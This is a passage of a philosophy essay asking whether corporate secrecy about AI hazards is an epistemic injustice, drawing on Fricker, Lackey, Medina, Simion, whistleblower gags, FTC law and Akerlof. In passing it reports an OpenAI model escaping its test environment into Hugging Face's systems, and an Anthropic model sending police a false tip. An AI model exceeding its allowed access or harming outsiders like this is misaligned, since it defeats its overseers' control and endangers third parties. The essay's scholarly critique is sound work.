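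Epistemic domination is the concept that fits best. Keith Harris defines it as a relation in which one party can control what evidence is available to another. Parents have this power over young children, and Harris sees nothing wrong with it if the children benefit. Mollema's examples of unjust domination include politicians who withhold information that only they can access. Domination can be structural and need not be conscious, so the term could describe a company whose legal control of its records keeps outsiders ignorant, even if nobody planned it.

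Mollema's summary of the category is narrower than Harris's definition because it requires one party to exert arbitrary control, not just be capable of control. Under Harris's definition, but not Mollema's summary, a company that voluntarily publishes everything it learns about hazards still dominates its users, because it could stop at any time. This follows the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which a slave is unfree even if the master is kind. It gives a reason to want disclosure laws even for well-behaved companies. But nearly everyone who keeps private records can control some of the evidence available to others, so the capacity for control cannot be enough for an injustice.

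"Zetetic injustice", from a Greek word for inquiry, means disabling someone's ability to inquire, which describes the pharmacologist's problem well. But the philosopher Martin Miragoli, who proposed the category, was mainly concerned with systems such as search engines that favour statistically dominant information. Mollema also classes zetetic injustice as interpersonal and incidental, whereas any outsider would face the pharmacologist's obstacles. The third category, participatory injustice, covers people shut out of a practice such as scientific research, so it could include the pharmacists whom the company never invites.

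Mollema intends the taxonomy to be descriptive and open-ended. Placing the AI case under domination identifies the relation between a company and the people who depend on its evidence, but does not settle whether the company's control is arbitrary.

### Does blaming the rules excuse the company?

The pharmacologist's story leaves out the most familiar kind of secrecy, in which someone decides to withhold a finding. Suppose the company's chief executive decides not to release a finished report on its assistant's dangerous advice. A philosopher who attributes the secrecy to trade secret law and competition may seem to excuse the executive.

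Trade secret law, however, allows owners to keep their secrets but does not generally require them to. Competition makes disclosure more costly, but developers' scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index vary widely, which suggests that they have considerable choice about how much to disclose. They also sell to different customers, and some may face stronger competition than others.

Symons and Alvarado complain that opaque software lets people in authority shift responsibility for a decision onto a process. An executive who says that the legal department would never allow publication may be shifting responsibility onto a rule in the same way. We can test this excuse by asking what would happen if someone else took over. If any successor who published would soon have to close the company, the rules explain most of the secrecy. If a successor could publish with only modest harm to the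 company, the executive is responsible for the decision.

Companies also help make the rules. If a company lobbies for a trade secret exemption in a disclosure bill and later relies on the exemption, it cannot treat the law as something it had no part in making.

Even a structural remedy depends on what individuals do with it. Christman argues that reforms work badly when the people who must carry them out do not share the values behind them, and gives the example of white resentment of affirmative action in the United States. Managers who see no point in disclosure will probably redact as much of their safety documents as California's SB 53 allows.

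A structural account should therefore explain why so many companies publish so little, while still leaving room to blame a particular company for withholding a particular report. It becomes an excuse only if we assume that explaining the general pattern also settles whether that company is to blame.

### When powerful people are ignorant too

Structural accounts usually start with a disadvantaged group, such as the people denied a decent education in Anderson's imagined society. Secrecy about AI hazards also keeps legislators, investors and wealthy users ignorant, and it would be strange to call them marginalised.

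Symons and Alvarado face a version of this problem, because the parole board and Rodriguez's lawyer could not see inside COMPAS either. They reply that the program harmed the board and the lawyer as knowers but did not wrong them, because they took part voluntarily and the decision was not about them. The department head, though fairly privileged, does suffer an injustice, because the dean has authority over the department. For Symons and Alvarado, what matters is a person's position in a particular relation, so the victim need not belong to an oppressed group. Klijnman (2023) similarly argues in *When Citizens Don’t Know Whom to Believe* that experts and other epistemically privileged people can suffer injustice when they give testimony.

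By this standard, an investor in an AI company looks like a member of the parole board, because the investor chose to take a risk in an uncertain business. A legislator looks more like Rodriguez's lawyer, who needs the information mainly to help someone else. A wealthy person who asks the assistant about her medicines is closer to Rodriguez, since the advice is about her. She chose to use the assistant, but that does little to justify a danger she had no way of knowing about. The Philadelphia police did not choose to receive the false tip that Anthropic's model sent them, so even a powerful institution can be in a position like Rodriguez's.

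This solution makes the term "subordinate" too broad. If people are subordinate whenever someone else knows more about a risk they face, then every airline passenger is subordinate to the airline. The term "marginalised" had the same problem when it seemed to apply to everyone outside a company.

Fricker's theory suggests another way that the secrecy could wrong a particular group. A gap in understanding that everyone shares can hurt one group far more than others, as the lack of a concept of sexual harassment hurt women. Everyone outside a company may lack the same fact about its AI assistant, but this ignorance is most dangerous for people who have no doctor to ask. It may still be unfair even though powerful people share it.

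People also differ in how well they can cope with an institution that tells them little. In *Institutional Opacity, Epistemic Vulnerability, Institutional Testimonial Justice*, Carel and Kidd call an institution opaque when the people who work in it or use it have trouble understanding and evaluating it. They think opacity is especially bad for people whose dealings with the institution have already made them vulnerable. Cardiff University's *Opacity and trust in institutions* accepts that some opacity is unavoidable, but points out that "knowing how to nose around" is a skill. The groups most likely to need social care or healthcare, or to end up in the criminal justice system, often lack it. A wealthy user of the medical assistant can hire a lawyer to ask questions, while a poorer one may not know whom to write to.

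*Understanding Epistemic Trust Injustices and Their Harms* (2018) connects this kind of disadvantage to trust. It argues that marginalised communities can suffer an injustice when scientists produce powerful knowledge in isolation from them and the conditions for responsibly trusting those scientists are missing. A community that medical researchers have mistreated might have good reason to doubt a company's assurance that its assistant is safe. If the company keeps its tests secret, the community has to choose between taking an unknown risk and giving up a tool that might help.

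Unequal exposure meets only part of Fricker's requirement. She asks what caused the gap as well as whom it hurts, and trade secret law protects companies in every industry for reasons that have little to do with people who lack a doctor. The law might survive because the people it hurts have so little influence, like non-voters whose interests politicians can ignore, and that would link the two. If more legislators relied on the assistant for medical advice, they might already have demanded its error rates. This is a guess, and supporting it would take evidence about who asked for disclosure and who defeated them.

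The answer will also vary between hazards. A faulty risk score harms people in the criminal justice system, and dangerous medical advice does the most harm to people with no other source of help. A pandemic started with an AI model's help would threaten almost everybody, although money would still buy some protection.

Secrecy can make it hard even to find out who is most exposed. Journalists who analysed COMPAS concluded that it made more errors about Black defendants than about white ones, but Symons and Alvarado report that the journalists' method was faulty. They add that checking a program for racial bias takes extensive expertise in statistics and data. An outsider who wanted to check the medical assistant for unequal error rates would also need the company's records.

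## Is deliberately keeping people ignorant an epistemic injustice?

Structural accounts work best when nobody planned the ignorance. When an executive deliberately hides a report, the people kept ignorant can complain of interference as well as a lack of information. Some philosophers call this kind of interference agential epistemic injustice. It occurs when someone unfairly constrains, manipulates or subverts another person's epistemic agency, meaning their inquiring, weighing evidence, forming beliefs and sharing what they know.

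### Believed only under pressure

The idea comes from work on police interrogation. Lackey's *False Confessions and Testimonial Injustice* (2020) discusses Juan Rivera, a nineteen-year-old former special education student. Detectives in Illinois questioned him for four days about the rape and murder of an eleven-year-old girl. He denied everything until around midnight on the fourth day, when he broke down and, according to the detectives, nodded. Jail staff then saw him beating his head against the wall of his cell. Within hours he signed a confession that the investigators had typed. It contained so many errors that they questioned him again and obtained another. Three juries convicted him, even though DNA testing eventually showed that semen from the scene was not his, and he served nineteen years.

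Fricker's theory is about speakers who get too little credibility, but Rivera's confession got far too much. Lackey describes the jurors as choosing between two versions of the same man, one who confessed under pressure and one who maintained his innocence for years afterwards. They could not believe both, so believing one meant disbelieving the other, even if Fricker is right that credibility usually isn't scarce.

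Lackey calls this wrong "agential testimonial injustice". It occurs when someone gets testimony by denying or subverting a speaker's epistemic agency, and hearers then give the speaker more credibility than the evidence warrants. The hearers treat the speaker as a giver of knowledge only when he is not speaking freely. Lackey compares this to ancient Athens, where courts usually admitted enslaved people's testimony only if it was taken under torture.

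The interrogators also wrong the speaker by extracting the testimony. American police may lie to suspects, and in 1989 an interrogator told seventeen-year-old Marty Tankleff that his father had woken from a coma and named him as his attacker. The father never regained consciousness. Tankleff became disoriented, confessed and immediately recanted. Some suspects in this position come to believe they are guilty, while others know they are innocent but confess to end the ordeal. Lackey thinks the interrogators subvert the agency of both groups, because what they say no longer depends on their own assessment of the evidence.

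A company that hides a test result does nothing like this to its users, who have given no testimony for anyone to believe too readily. To cover them, Lackey's account would have to drop its requirement of excess credibility and count interference with what people believe as well as with what they say. The cases of suspects who come to believe in their own guilt suggest how the account might extend to beliefs. But interrogators change suspects' beliefs through pressure and lies, and a company that merely stays silent uses neither.

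### Medina's wider category

José Medina's *Agential Epistemic Injustice and Collective Epistemic Resistance in the Criminal Justice System* (2021) treats the false confessions Lackey discusses as one of three kinds of agential injustice. In another, hearers turn what someone says into a different act, as when guards treat a prisoner's call for help as a request for special treatment. In the third, hearers ignore a person's words or respond discouragingly, so the words don't have the effects they should. Medina's *Group agential epistemic injustice* (2022) adds that institutions can neutralise a marginalised group even while including it. An AI company might do this by inviting patients' groups to comment on its medical assistant and then not reading their comments.

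All these people are trying to tell somebody something, but Medina's general definition is broader. According to *epistemic agential injustice*, an entry in Concept Cartography's online glossary, it covers any case in which the exercise of epistemic agency is "unfairly constrained, manipulated, or subverted". The entry also quotes Medina's example of American prisons, which block prisoners from learning together about their living conditions and their own bodies. This example is much closer to corporate secrecy. A prison that hid its water test results from the people drinking the water would be doing roughly what a company does when it hides a product's dangers from its users.

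But Medina's definition applies only to members of marginalised groups, and it describes their mistreatment as discriminatory. Both restrictions would have to be removed for it to cover the users of an AI assistant, and only the word "unfairly" would then separate injustices from acceptable constraints. Medina accepts, for example, that the police may stop a suspect from contacting people who could destroy evidence. If discrimination no longer explains why a constraint is unfair, the obvious alternative is a theory of what people are entitled to know, such as Kurtulmuş and Irzık's. The agential account would then depend on the distributive one, though it would add that a particular agent had done something to the people who lacked that knowledge.

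### Lying about someone's own life

Fricker's claim that hermeneutical injustice has no culprit is hardest to defend when somebody lies. Federico Luzzi's *Deception-Based Hermeneutical Injustice* (2024) describes carers who deceive intersex people about the surgery they had as babies, for example by saying that a medically unnecessary operation treated a condition that required surgery. McGlynn notes that the carers may mean well. They are still easy to identify as the people who left someone with a false account of their own body.

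In McGlynn's variant of Wendy Sanford's story, somebody deliberately keeps the concept of postpartum depression from her. The culprit is equally obvious here, and might be a doctor who steers her away from the workshop where she would have learned the concept.

Sanford had no concept of postpartum depression, whereas someone who had surgery as a baby may know what "intersex" means and lack only the information that it applies to them. On the account in Fricker's 2016 paper, that would be a problem of evidence. Luzzi's cases therefore challenge Fricker's distinction between facts and concepts as well as her claim about culprits. If these cases are hermeneutical injustices, hiding a fact can be one, provided the fact would help people understand something that has happened to them.

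This would include some victims of corporate secrecy. A woman who falls ill after following the assistant's advice on a combination of medicines may blame herself for misreading it, even though the company knows that the assistant often gets that combination wrong. The analysts who kept "decision drift" to themselves would also be culprits. But it would still exclude people whom the hazard has not yet harmed.

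Marginalisation is a further obstacle. *Deception-Based Hermeneutical Injustice* cites Teri Merrick, who defends intersex people's complaint that a 2005 conference revised the medical vocabulary for their conditions without listening to them enough. Users of an AI assistant do not form a group with a comparable history of marginalisation, although some belong to groups that have one.

People can also have a concept and be misled about what it covers. Katharine Jenkins, whom Luzzi also cites, argues that myths about domestic abuse leave some victims with a faulty working idea of it, so they fail to recognise their own experience as abuse. An AI company could cause a similar failure by discussing only extreme cases of chatbot dependence, such as users who think they are married to a chatbot. A woman with decision drift would then know that dependence exists but conclude that she didn't have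 it.

Fricker can reply, as she did about Ripley, that deliberate manipulation is a related but different wrong. She meant her label for people who are "ingenuously" downgraded or disadvantaged, that is, by someone acting without guile. The doctor who keeps Sanford away from the workshop is not ingenuous. But the reply fits some of the carers less well, because they may sincerely but wrongly believe that the child could never cope with the truth.

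The reply also classifies wrongs by the wrongdoer's state of mind, but Sanford blames herself for her misery whether or not someone planned it. It keeps deliberate interference out of Fricker's two original kinds of injustice but gives no reason why such interference could not be a further kind.

### Blocked or only uninformed?

Whether silence interferes with people's epistemic agency depends on what that agency is. In *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, Simion examines the account in Lackey's 2023 book *Criminal Epistemic Injustice*, which says that people exercise epistemic agency in testifying when their testimony responds to reasons or evidence. Lackey lists three ways interrogators can undermine a suspect's agency. They bypass it if they wear him down with sleep deprivation, which gives him no evidence that he is guilty. They exploit it if they lie to him and rely on him to reason sensibly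 from the lie. They subvert it if they threaten him with execution, so that confessing is his only real option.

Simion objects that Lackey's account excuses bad thinkers too easily. For example, George believes Dan, a notorious liar, over Anna, an expert, because Anna is a woman. George's belief does not respond to the evidence, so on Lackey's account it would not be an exercise of his epistemic agency. Yet the mistake is his own in a way that a tortured suspect's confession is not. The same problem arises with people who lie for fun.

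On Simion's alternative, Exercise Minimalism, a person's action is an exercise of their epistemic agency if and only if epistemic norms govern the action and the person has an unobstructed capacity to respond to the reasons those norms generate. "Action" here includes holding a belief. People can have a capacity they are unable to use. A piano virtuoso under water, for example, still knows how to play but can't. The obstruction can come from a person's surroundings, like the water, or from their condition, as when days of interrogation leave a suspect unable to think.

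A user may believe that the medical assistant is safe because it has always given her good advice. Epistemic norms govern her belief, and she responds properly to the evidence she has. If the company showed her its estimate of how often the assistant gives dangerous answers, she would change her mind. The company has withheld evidence from her without impairing her capacity to respond to it.

Secrecy can keep her from knowing about the danger without obstructing her as the water obstructs the pianist. Simion does count some misleading surroundings as obstacles to knowledge. In Fake Barn County, an example invented by a philosopher, most of the apparent barns are painted fronts, so a visitor who happens to look at a real barn still doesn't know that it is one. The company's users similarly can't learn of the danger, however well they reason. But being unable to know something is different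 from being unable to respond to evidence. Simion says that suspects who confess because of a lie are exercising their epistemic agency, since the interrogators gave them misleading evidence but left their capacity to respond to it unobstructed. If a lie doesn't obstruct that capacity, silence can hardly do so.

The answer changes when somebody starts to investigate, because Simion includes inquiry among the activities that epistemic norms govern. The pharmacologist who suspected the assistant has reasons to run more tests, and if the company closes her account to stop her, she can't act on those reasons. She is then like the driver in another of Simion's examples, in which someone locks the driver in a car within sight of a drowning child. So on this view, a company obstructs people's agency when it stops them from finding something out, but not when it merely fails to tell them.

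Simion agrees with Lackey that exploiting someone's epistemic agency is also an injustice, even though nothing obstructs the victim's reasoning. Many users reasonably assume that if a product were dangerous, its maker would have warned them. A company that stays silent because it expects them to assume this exploits their good sense, much as Tankleff's interrogator exploited his.

The assumption is most reasonable when a company usually discloses what it finds. So a developer that publishes a long safety report but leaves out one bad result may exploit its readers more than a developer that publishes nothing, because nobody should be reassured by complete silence. This argument applies only to companies that rely on being trusted. Anthropic was not exploiting anyone's trust in this way while it had not noticed the false tip to the Philadelphia police in its logs.

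### Staff who may not speak

A company's employees often have the information that outsiders lack. Their complaint is that the company stops them from sharing it.

The best-known case concerns exit agreements at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how a researcher there, Daniel Kokotajlo, had to choose in 2024 between nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned and his freedom to warn the public. To keep the equity, he would have had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused, and although the law offered him little protection, OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

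A confidentiality agreement stops people from revealing certain information. A non-disparagement agreement stops them from criticising the company, even if everything they say is already public. Someone bound by both can neither disclose a test result nor say that the company takes too many risks.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also noted that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The letter was an example of what Medina calls epistemic activism, in which people who cannot get a hearing alone act as a group, except that Medina writes about prisoners.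 His definition would have to change to include well-paid AI researchers, who are hardly a marginalised group.

### Whom does a gag wrong?

A company that gags an employee wants her silence because people would probably believe her. Since the company does not underrate her credibility, the gag is not a testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. But it does restrict her epistemic agency, which includes telling others what she knows.

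Whether the restriction wrongs an engineer depends largely on how the company gets her signature. If she agrees to protect trade secrets in return for a good salary, she has made an ordinary bargain. If the company threatens to take back what she has already earned, the case is closer to Lackey's examples of coercion, which Lackey compares to a robbery at gunpoint. The comparison is not exact, because Kokotajlo could refuse and did. A colleague with debts and a family might have felt unable to. In Simion's terms, she would still be able to weigh her reasons for speaking, but her financial reasons for staying silent would outweigh them.

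The public's complaint is separate from the employee's, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, an employee willingly accepts $10 million to keep quiet about a dangerous flaw. The people who use the product have a complaint, even though she has none. In the second, an employee wants to criticise her former employer over a flaw that newspapers have already reported in full, but her contract forbids it. The company is stopping her from saying what she thinks, even though the public already has the facts it needs. A gag can therefore wrong the employee, the public or both, and the public's claim depends on what the employee would have told them.

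Gags also affect how people interpret what employees do say. Lackey imagines a woman who tells the police that her partner has never abused her while he is sitting beside her, then retracts this once she has escaped his control. If the police give much more weight to her first statement for no good reason, she suffers an agential testimonial injustice. Suppose an engineer under a non-disparagement agreement praises her company's safety work in an interview. After the company releases her, she says she was worried all along. If commentators who know about the agreement quote her earlier praise to discredit her, they too are giving more weight to what she said when she was less free to speak.

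Lackey's account needs less changing to fit this case than any other case of corporate secrecy. But this case may not involve prejudice, which Lackey mostly accepts as a requirement for the sake of argument. Lackey finds prejudice in the false confession cases by treating "suspects" and "criminals" as social groups that people distrust. "Disgruntled former employees" might be another such group.

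### Whistleblower protection

American law gives AI whistleblowers uneven protection. Sayidali and colleagues explain that there is no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken the law, but it protects only government employees. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal conduct. California's SB 53 protects AI staff who warn about safety, but only if the risk is catastrophic, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who warned that the medical assistant was injuring people one at a time might not qualify for that protection.

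Sayidali and colleagues give a more dramatic example. While OpenAI was testing a model's hacking skills in 2026, the model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned the government.

Several proposals would fill the gap. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger. In June 2026 two senators proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A House discussion draft from the same month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section on whistleblowers. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August.

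The proposals would make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers, but that helps only people who have already decided to speak. In March the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that sweeping agreements deter employees from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know that they are void. A company that knowingly uses a void agreement keeps its staff ignorant of their rights so that they won't tell the public about the hazard.

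Under Rule 21F-17, the Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a company for imposing a silencing agreement, even if the agreement silences no one. One such case ended in an $18 million penalty. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded, wants a similar ban for AI companies, along with protection for employees who go public when other channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent. Protecting these employees would matter to users, because a warning that reaches only officials may leave users ignorant.

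It is also hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and gave another reason, which she disputes. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, and colleagues thinking of speaking up have to decide without knowing.

### Choosing not to know

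A company can avoid having findings to hide by not testing its AI for hazards. This seems to fit what Pohlhaus (2012), in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, calls wilful hermeneutical ignorance. Pohlhaus argues that people's position in society affects what they notice, and that they depend on others for the concepts they think with. People in dominant positions can therefore stay ignorant by declining to learn concepts that others have worked out. They "continue to misunderstand and misinterpret the world" even though marginalised people have offered them a better account (Pohlhaus, quoted in Concept Cartography's *willful hermeneutical ignorance*).

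Pohlhaus applies this to the trial of Tom Robinson. On this kind of reading, the jurors distrust his word and have also never taken in what black people in Maycomb understand about their own lives, so his pity for a white woman makes no sense to them. Unlike Fricker's hermeneutical injustice, this kind has culprits, because the concepts exist and the jurors could learn them.

An AI company would fit the description if it refused to learn from the people its product was harming. Suppose teenagers told a chatbot's makers about decision drift, in their own slang and with good examples, and the company's staff kept recording every complaint as "low engagement with offline activities". The staff would be refusing to use a better concept that the teenagers had given them.

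Refusing to run a test is usually different from what Pohlhaus describes. A company that decides not to measure how often its assistant gives dangerous advice in Vietnamese already has the concepts it needs. It is avoiding the result, which it can do without rejecting anything others have offered it. Pohlhaus's concept covers this company only if it also ignores people who have tried to explain the problem.

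Two ideas from the agential literature explain its fault better. Lackey points out that evidence can undermine a belief even if the believer ignores it, because people are responsible for doubts they should have had. If hundreds of users have complained, managers who say "we have no evidence of a problem" cannot defend their confidence by saying they never investigated. Simion adds that people can obstruct their own capacities. A driver who locks himself in his car as soon as he sees a child drowning is unable to save her, but he is to blame for that. Likewise, managers who cancel a study because they fear the result cannot excuse their silence by saying they did not know.

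That shows the companies are to blame for their own ignorance. It is harder to show that they have interfered with anyone else's epistemic agency, since their users can inquire just as well as before. Kurtulmuş and Irzık's theory handles this case more easily because it requires institutions to produce the knowledge people need.

The agential complaint becomes much stronger if the company also keeps others from investigating. Outside researchers often depend on access that a company can withdraw under its terms of service, and some risk a lawsuit if they test a system without permission. Sayidali and colleagues observe that the federal proposals would protect people the company pays, but not unpaid academics or volunteer testers. Even under these proposals, a company that has chosen not to know about a hazard could cut off an outsider who was about to discover it.

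## What does the ordinary complaint of unfair information asymmetry already cover?

A person doesn't need the concept of epistemic injustice to object when a company hides a danger from her. She can say that the company knew something she needed to know and took advantage of her ignorance. Economists call this difference in knowledge an information asymmetry, and ordinary morality and consumer law have long treated some asymmetries as unfair. The concept of epistemic injustice has to capture something that this complaint misses.

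### When only the seller knows

*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, analyses the market for used cars. An owner who has driven a car for a while has a good idea whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. Owners of good cars tend to keep them rather than sell at that price, so most of the cars on sale are lemons.

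Akerlof's mathematical example shows that the market can disappear altogether. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so both sides could gain from the sale of any car. If the price is 1, owners will sell only cars of quality 1 or less. These cars have an average quality of 0.5, so a typical one is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. If the price falls to 0.75, owners withdraw the better cars and the average falls again. At any price, a typical car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

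The owners in this example know more than the buyers, and both groups lose sales that would have benefited them, even though no one has lied or done anything else wrong.

Sometimes the customer knows more than the seller. Akerlof uses the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. Applicants could judge their own health better than the insurer could, and as premiums rose, the healthier ones dropped out.

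People also often seek out those who know more than they do, as a patient does when she consults a doctor. Akerlof lists several institutions that make it safer to deal with better-informed people, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors and lawyers. A brand name helps because customers can stop buying from a company if they find out that its product was bad. It therefore puts little pressure on a company whose customers never trace the harm to its product.

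### What makes an asymmetry unfair

If knowing more than someone else is not wrong in itself, the wrong must lie in what the better-informed person does. One possibility is deception, as when a car dealer winds back the odometer. A dealer can also deceive without saying anything false, for example by praising the new tyres and recent service so that the buyer assumes the brakes work.

A dealer who says nothing about the car may not deceive anyone, especially if he sells it "as seen". But if he knows the brakes are about to fail, he has a duty to warn the buyer, because the danger is serious and he could easily prevent the harm.

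People can also exploit someone's ignorance when there is no danger. Suppose an art dealer buys a valuable painting for $50 from a widow who thinks it is a print. He doesn't lie to her, but he knows she would refuse if she knew what it was. It is hard to say how far this complaint extends. An investor who has studied an industry for years also profits from knowing more than the people who sell her their shares, and few would say she must show them her research first.

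A fourth wrong is imposing a risk on people without their informed consent. A patient who agrees to an operation after hearing that it carries a 2% risk of paralysis has not agreed to a 10% risk. A surgeon who knew the true figure has made the patient's decision for her, even if the operation goes well. Patients can consent without anyone knowing the exact risk, as when a surgeon admits that nobody knows how dangerous an experimental treatment is.

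None of these complaints depends on prejudice. A surgeon who hides the risk from a patient lacks her consent, whether he hides it out of greed or because he thinks she is stupid.

### Deception and failure to warn in law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC treats information that significantly involves health or safety as material. It does not have to show that the practice actually misled anyone.

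Silence is harder to classify as deception. The FTC counts an omission as misleading if the missing information was needed to keep a claim or a reasonable expectation from being misleading, but it says some omissions are not deceptive even if the information would have helped consumers. So a company that leaves out a bad test result while advertising its AI assistant's safety is easier to accuse of deception than one that leaves out the same result but advertises only the assistant's speed.

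The ban on unfair practices can cover a company that stays silent, even if it makes no misleading claim. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC's examples include sellers who "withhold or fail to generate" critical data about price or performance. This standard could apply to a company that never tested its product, whereas California's deadline for reporting AI incidents starts only when the developer discovers one. The FTC recognises that consumers could avoid many injuries by hiring experts to test everything they buy, but that few could afford to.

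The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1984) include a case about a hidden danger in International Harvester tractors. The fuel tank was in front of the driver, and pressure could build up as the tank heated. If the driver took off the cap while the tractor was running or still hot, fuel could shoot out and catch fire. Some drivers were seriously injured and others died. The judge who first heard the case found that the company knew or should have known about the hazard by 1963 but did not adequately warn its customers until 1980.

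The company argued that drivers could have avoided injury by following certain safety rules. The judge replied that the drivers first needed to know about the danger, and that their ignorance was excusable because even some of the company's own engineers were unaware of it. One engineer with forty years' experience of tractors said he could not conceive of such an accident.

The judge found the company's silence both unfair and deceptive, although it had made no explicit claim about safety. The judge reasoned that anyone who sells a tractor implies that it is safe for its intended use, apart from obvious or well-known hazards. The full Commission later upheld only part of the decision, so the judge's reasoning is not a reliable guide to what the law requires.

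Product liability law lets people sue over injuries caused by defective products. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, inadequate warnings can make a product defective. This applies when reasonable warnings could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk of harm, and leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe" (quoted in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship).

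A manufacturer's duty to warn can continue after the sale. The law firm Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) discusses a ruling about faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars. Supporters of the continuing duty say manufacturers learn of defects after the sale and are best placed to pass on the information. Opponents reply that owners are hard to find when a product often changes hands. The Restatement of Torts adopted the duty in 1998, but the law did not immediately become uniform. For example, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire had to consider before a trial whether that state would recognise it. A company that runs an online AI assistant can more easily reach the people it needs to warn, because it can put a notice on the screen.

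The duty to warn does not require a company to warn about every risk. As Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains, warnings cost so little that leaving one out can look negligent even if it would have prevented only a modest number of injuries. But too many warnings may confuse people or make them stop paying attention.

### The FTC inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the subpoenas were part of an inquiry begun in the summer. Walker's (2026) *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* reports that the inquiry came amid scrutiny of AI security incidents previously unknown to the public.

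Each FTC subpoena ran to more than 50 pages. A source said the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the FTC (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. The subpoenas are for gathering evidence and do not mean that either company has broken the law.

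Asking for both marketing materials and incident records lets the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. But some organisations affected by the incidents were not acting as customers. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Under a law about deceiving consumers, these incidents matter mainly as evidence of whether the companies were honest with their customers about the risks.

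By mid-October, at least eight states were also suing OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports their allegation that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The states also allege harm to the wider public, and Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". If that threat is real, it would be odd to describe it mainly as an injury to ChatGPT's customers.

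### A risk of 2% or 10%

These complaints cover cases like the following. Suppose each user gains 30 from an AI system, after paying for it, but the system may go wrong and cost her 1,000. Users believe the chance of this is 2%, so they accept an expected loss of 20 and think they will come out 10 ahead on average. The company knows the chance is 10%, which makes the expected loss 100 and leaves users 70 worse off on average. Users would refuse the system if they knew this.

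What the company has done wrong depends partly on how users came to believe the 2% figure. If the company made it up, it lied to them. If the figure came from an honest early test and the company kept quiet when a later test found 10%, it has let users keep a reasonable belief that it knows is false. If users guessed the figure from their experience of other products, the company may not have deceived them, but it has failed to warn them. In every case, users have accepted a much smaller risk than the one they face.

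The company could also exploit their ignorance in a bargain. Suppose it normally has to compensate anyone who loses the 1,000, and it offers users 25 each to give up this right. Users who believe the risk is 2% value the right at 20, so they accept. The right is actually worth 100, so the company expects to gain 75 from each of them.

About 900 of every 1,000 users will be lucky and come out 30 ahead. They may have nothing to sue for, but the company misled them or failed to warn them, just as it did the unlucky 100, and they too took a gamble they would have refused.

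Secrecy can hurt even someone who would have used the system anyway. Suppose a user has no good alternative and gains 150 from the system, so she would use it even if she knew it carried a 10% risk of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 100. She could also spend 30 on a precaution that halves the risk. If the company's silence leaves her thinking the risk is 2%, she skips the precaution because she expects it to save her only 10 on average. At the true risk of 10%, it would save her 50, so the silence leaves her 20 worse off on average.

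If the true risk were 2.5%, ordinary users would still gain 5 on average. The company would still know more than they did, but they would have a much weaker complaint about its silence unless it had lied to them. The unfairness depends on what they could have done with the missing information.

Akerlof's buyers buy too little because they know they cannot judge quality, whereas the users in this example buy too much because they think they know the risk. But if these users learn that some companies hide risks, they may stop trusting careful companies too. Suppose a competitor's system has only a 1% risk, but users cannot tell the two systems apart and assume an average risk of 5.5%. They expect to lose 55 from either system and refuse both, although the safer one would leave them 20 ahead on average. Akerlof counts this kind of damage to honest businesses among the costs of dishonesty.

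For users, the ordinary complaint explains most of what is wrong with the secrecy. It also applies to the tobacco companies, which denied a danger they knew about. The complaint holds regardless of what the companies thought of smokers.

### Someone who cannot refuse

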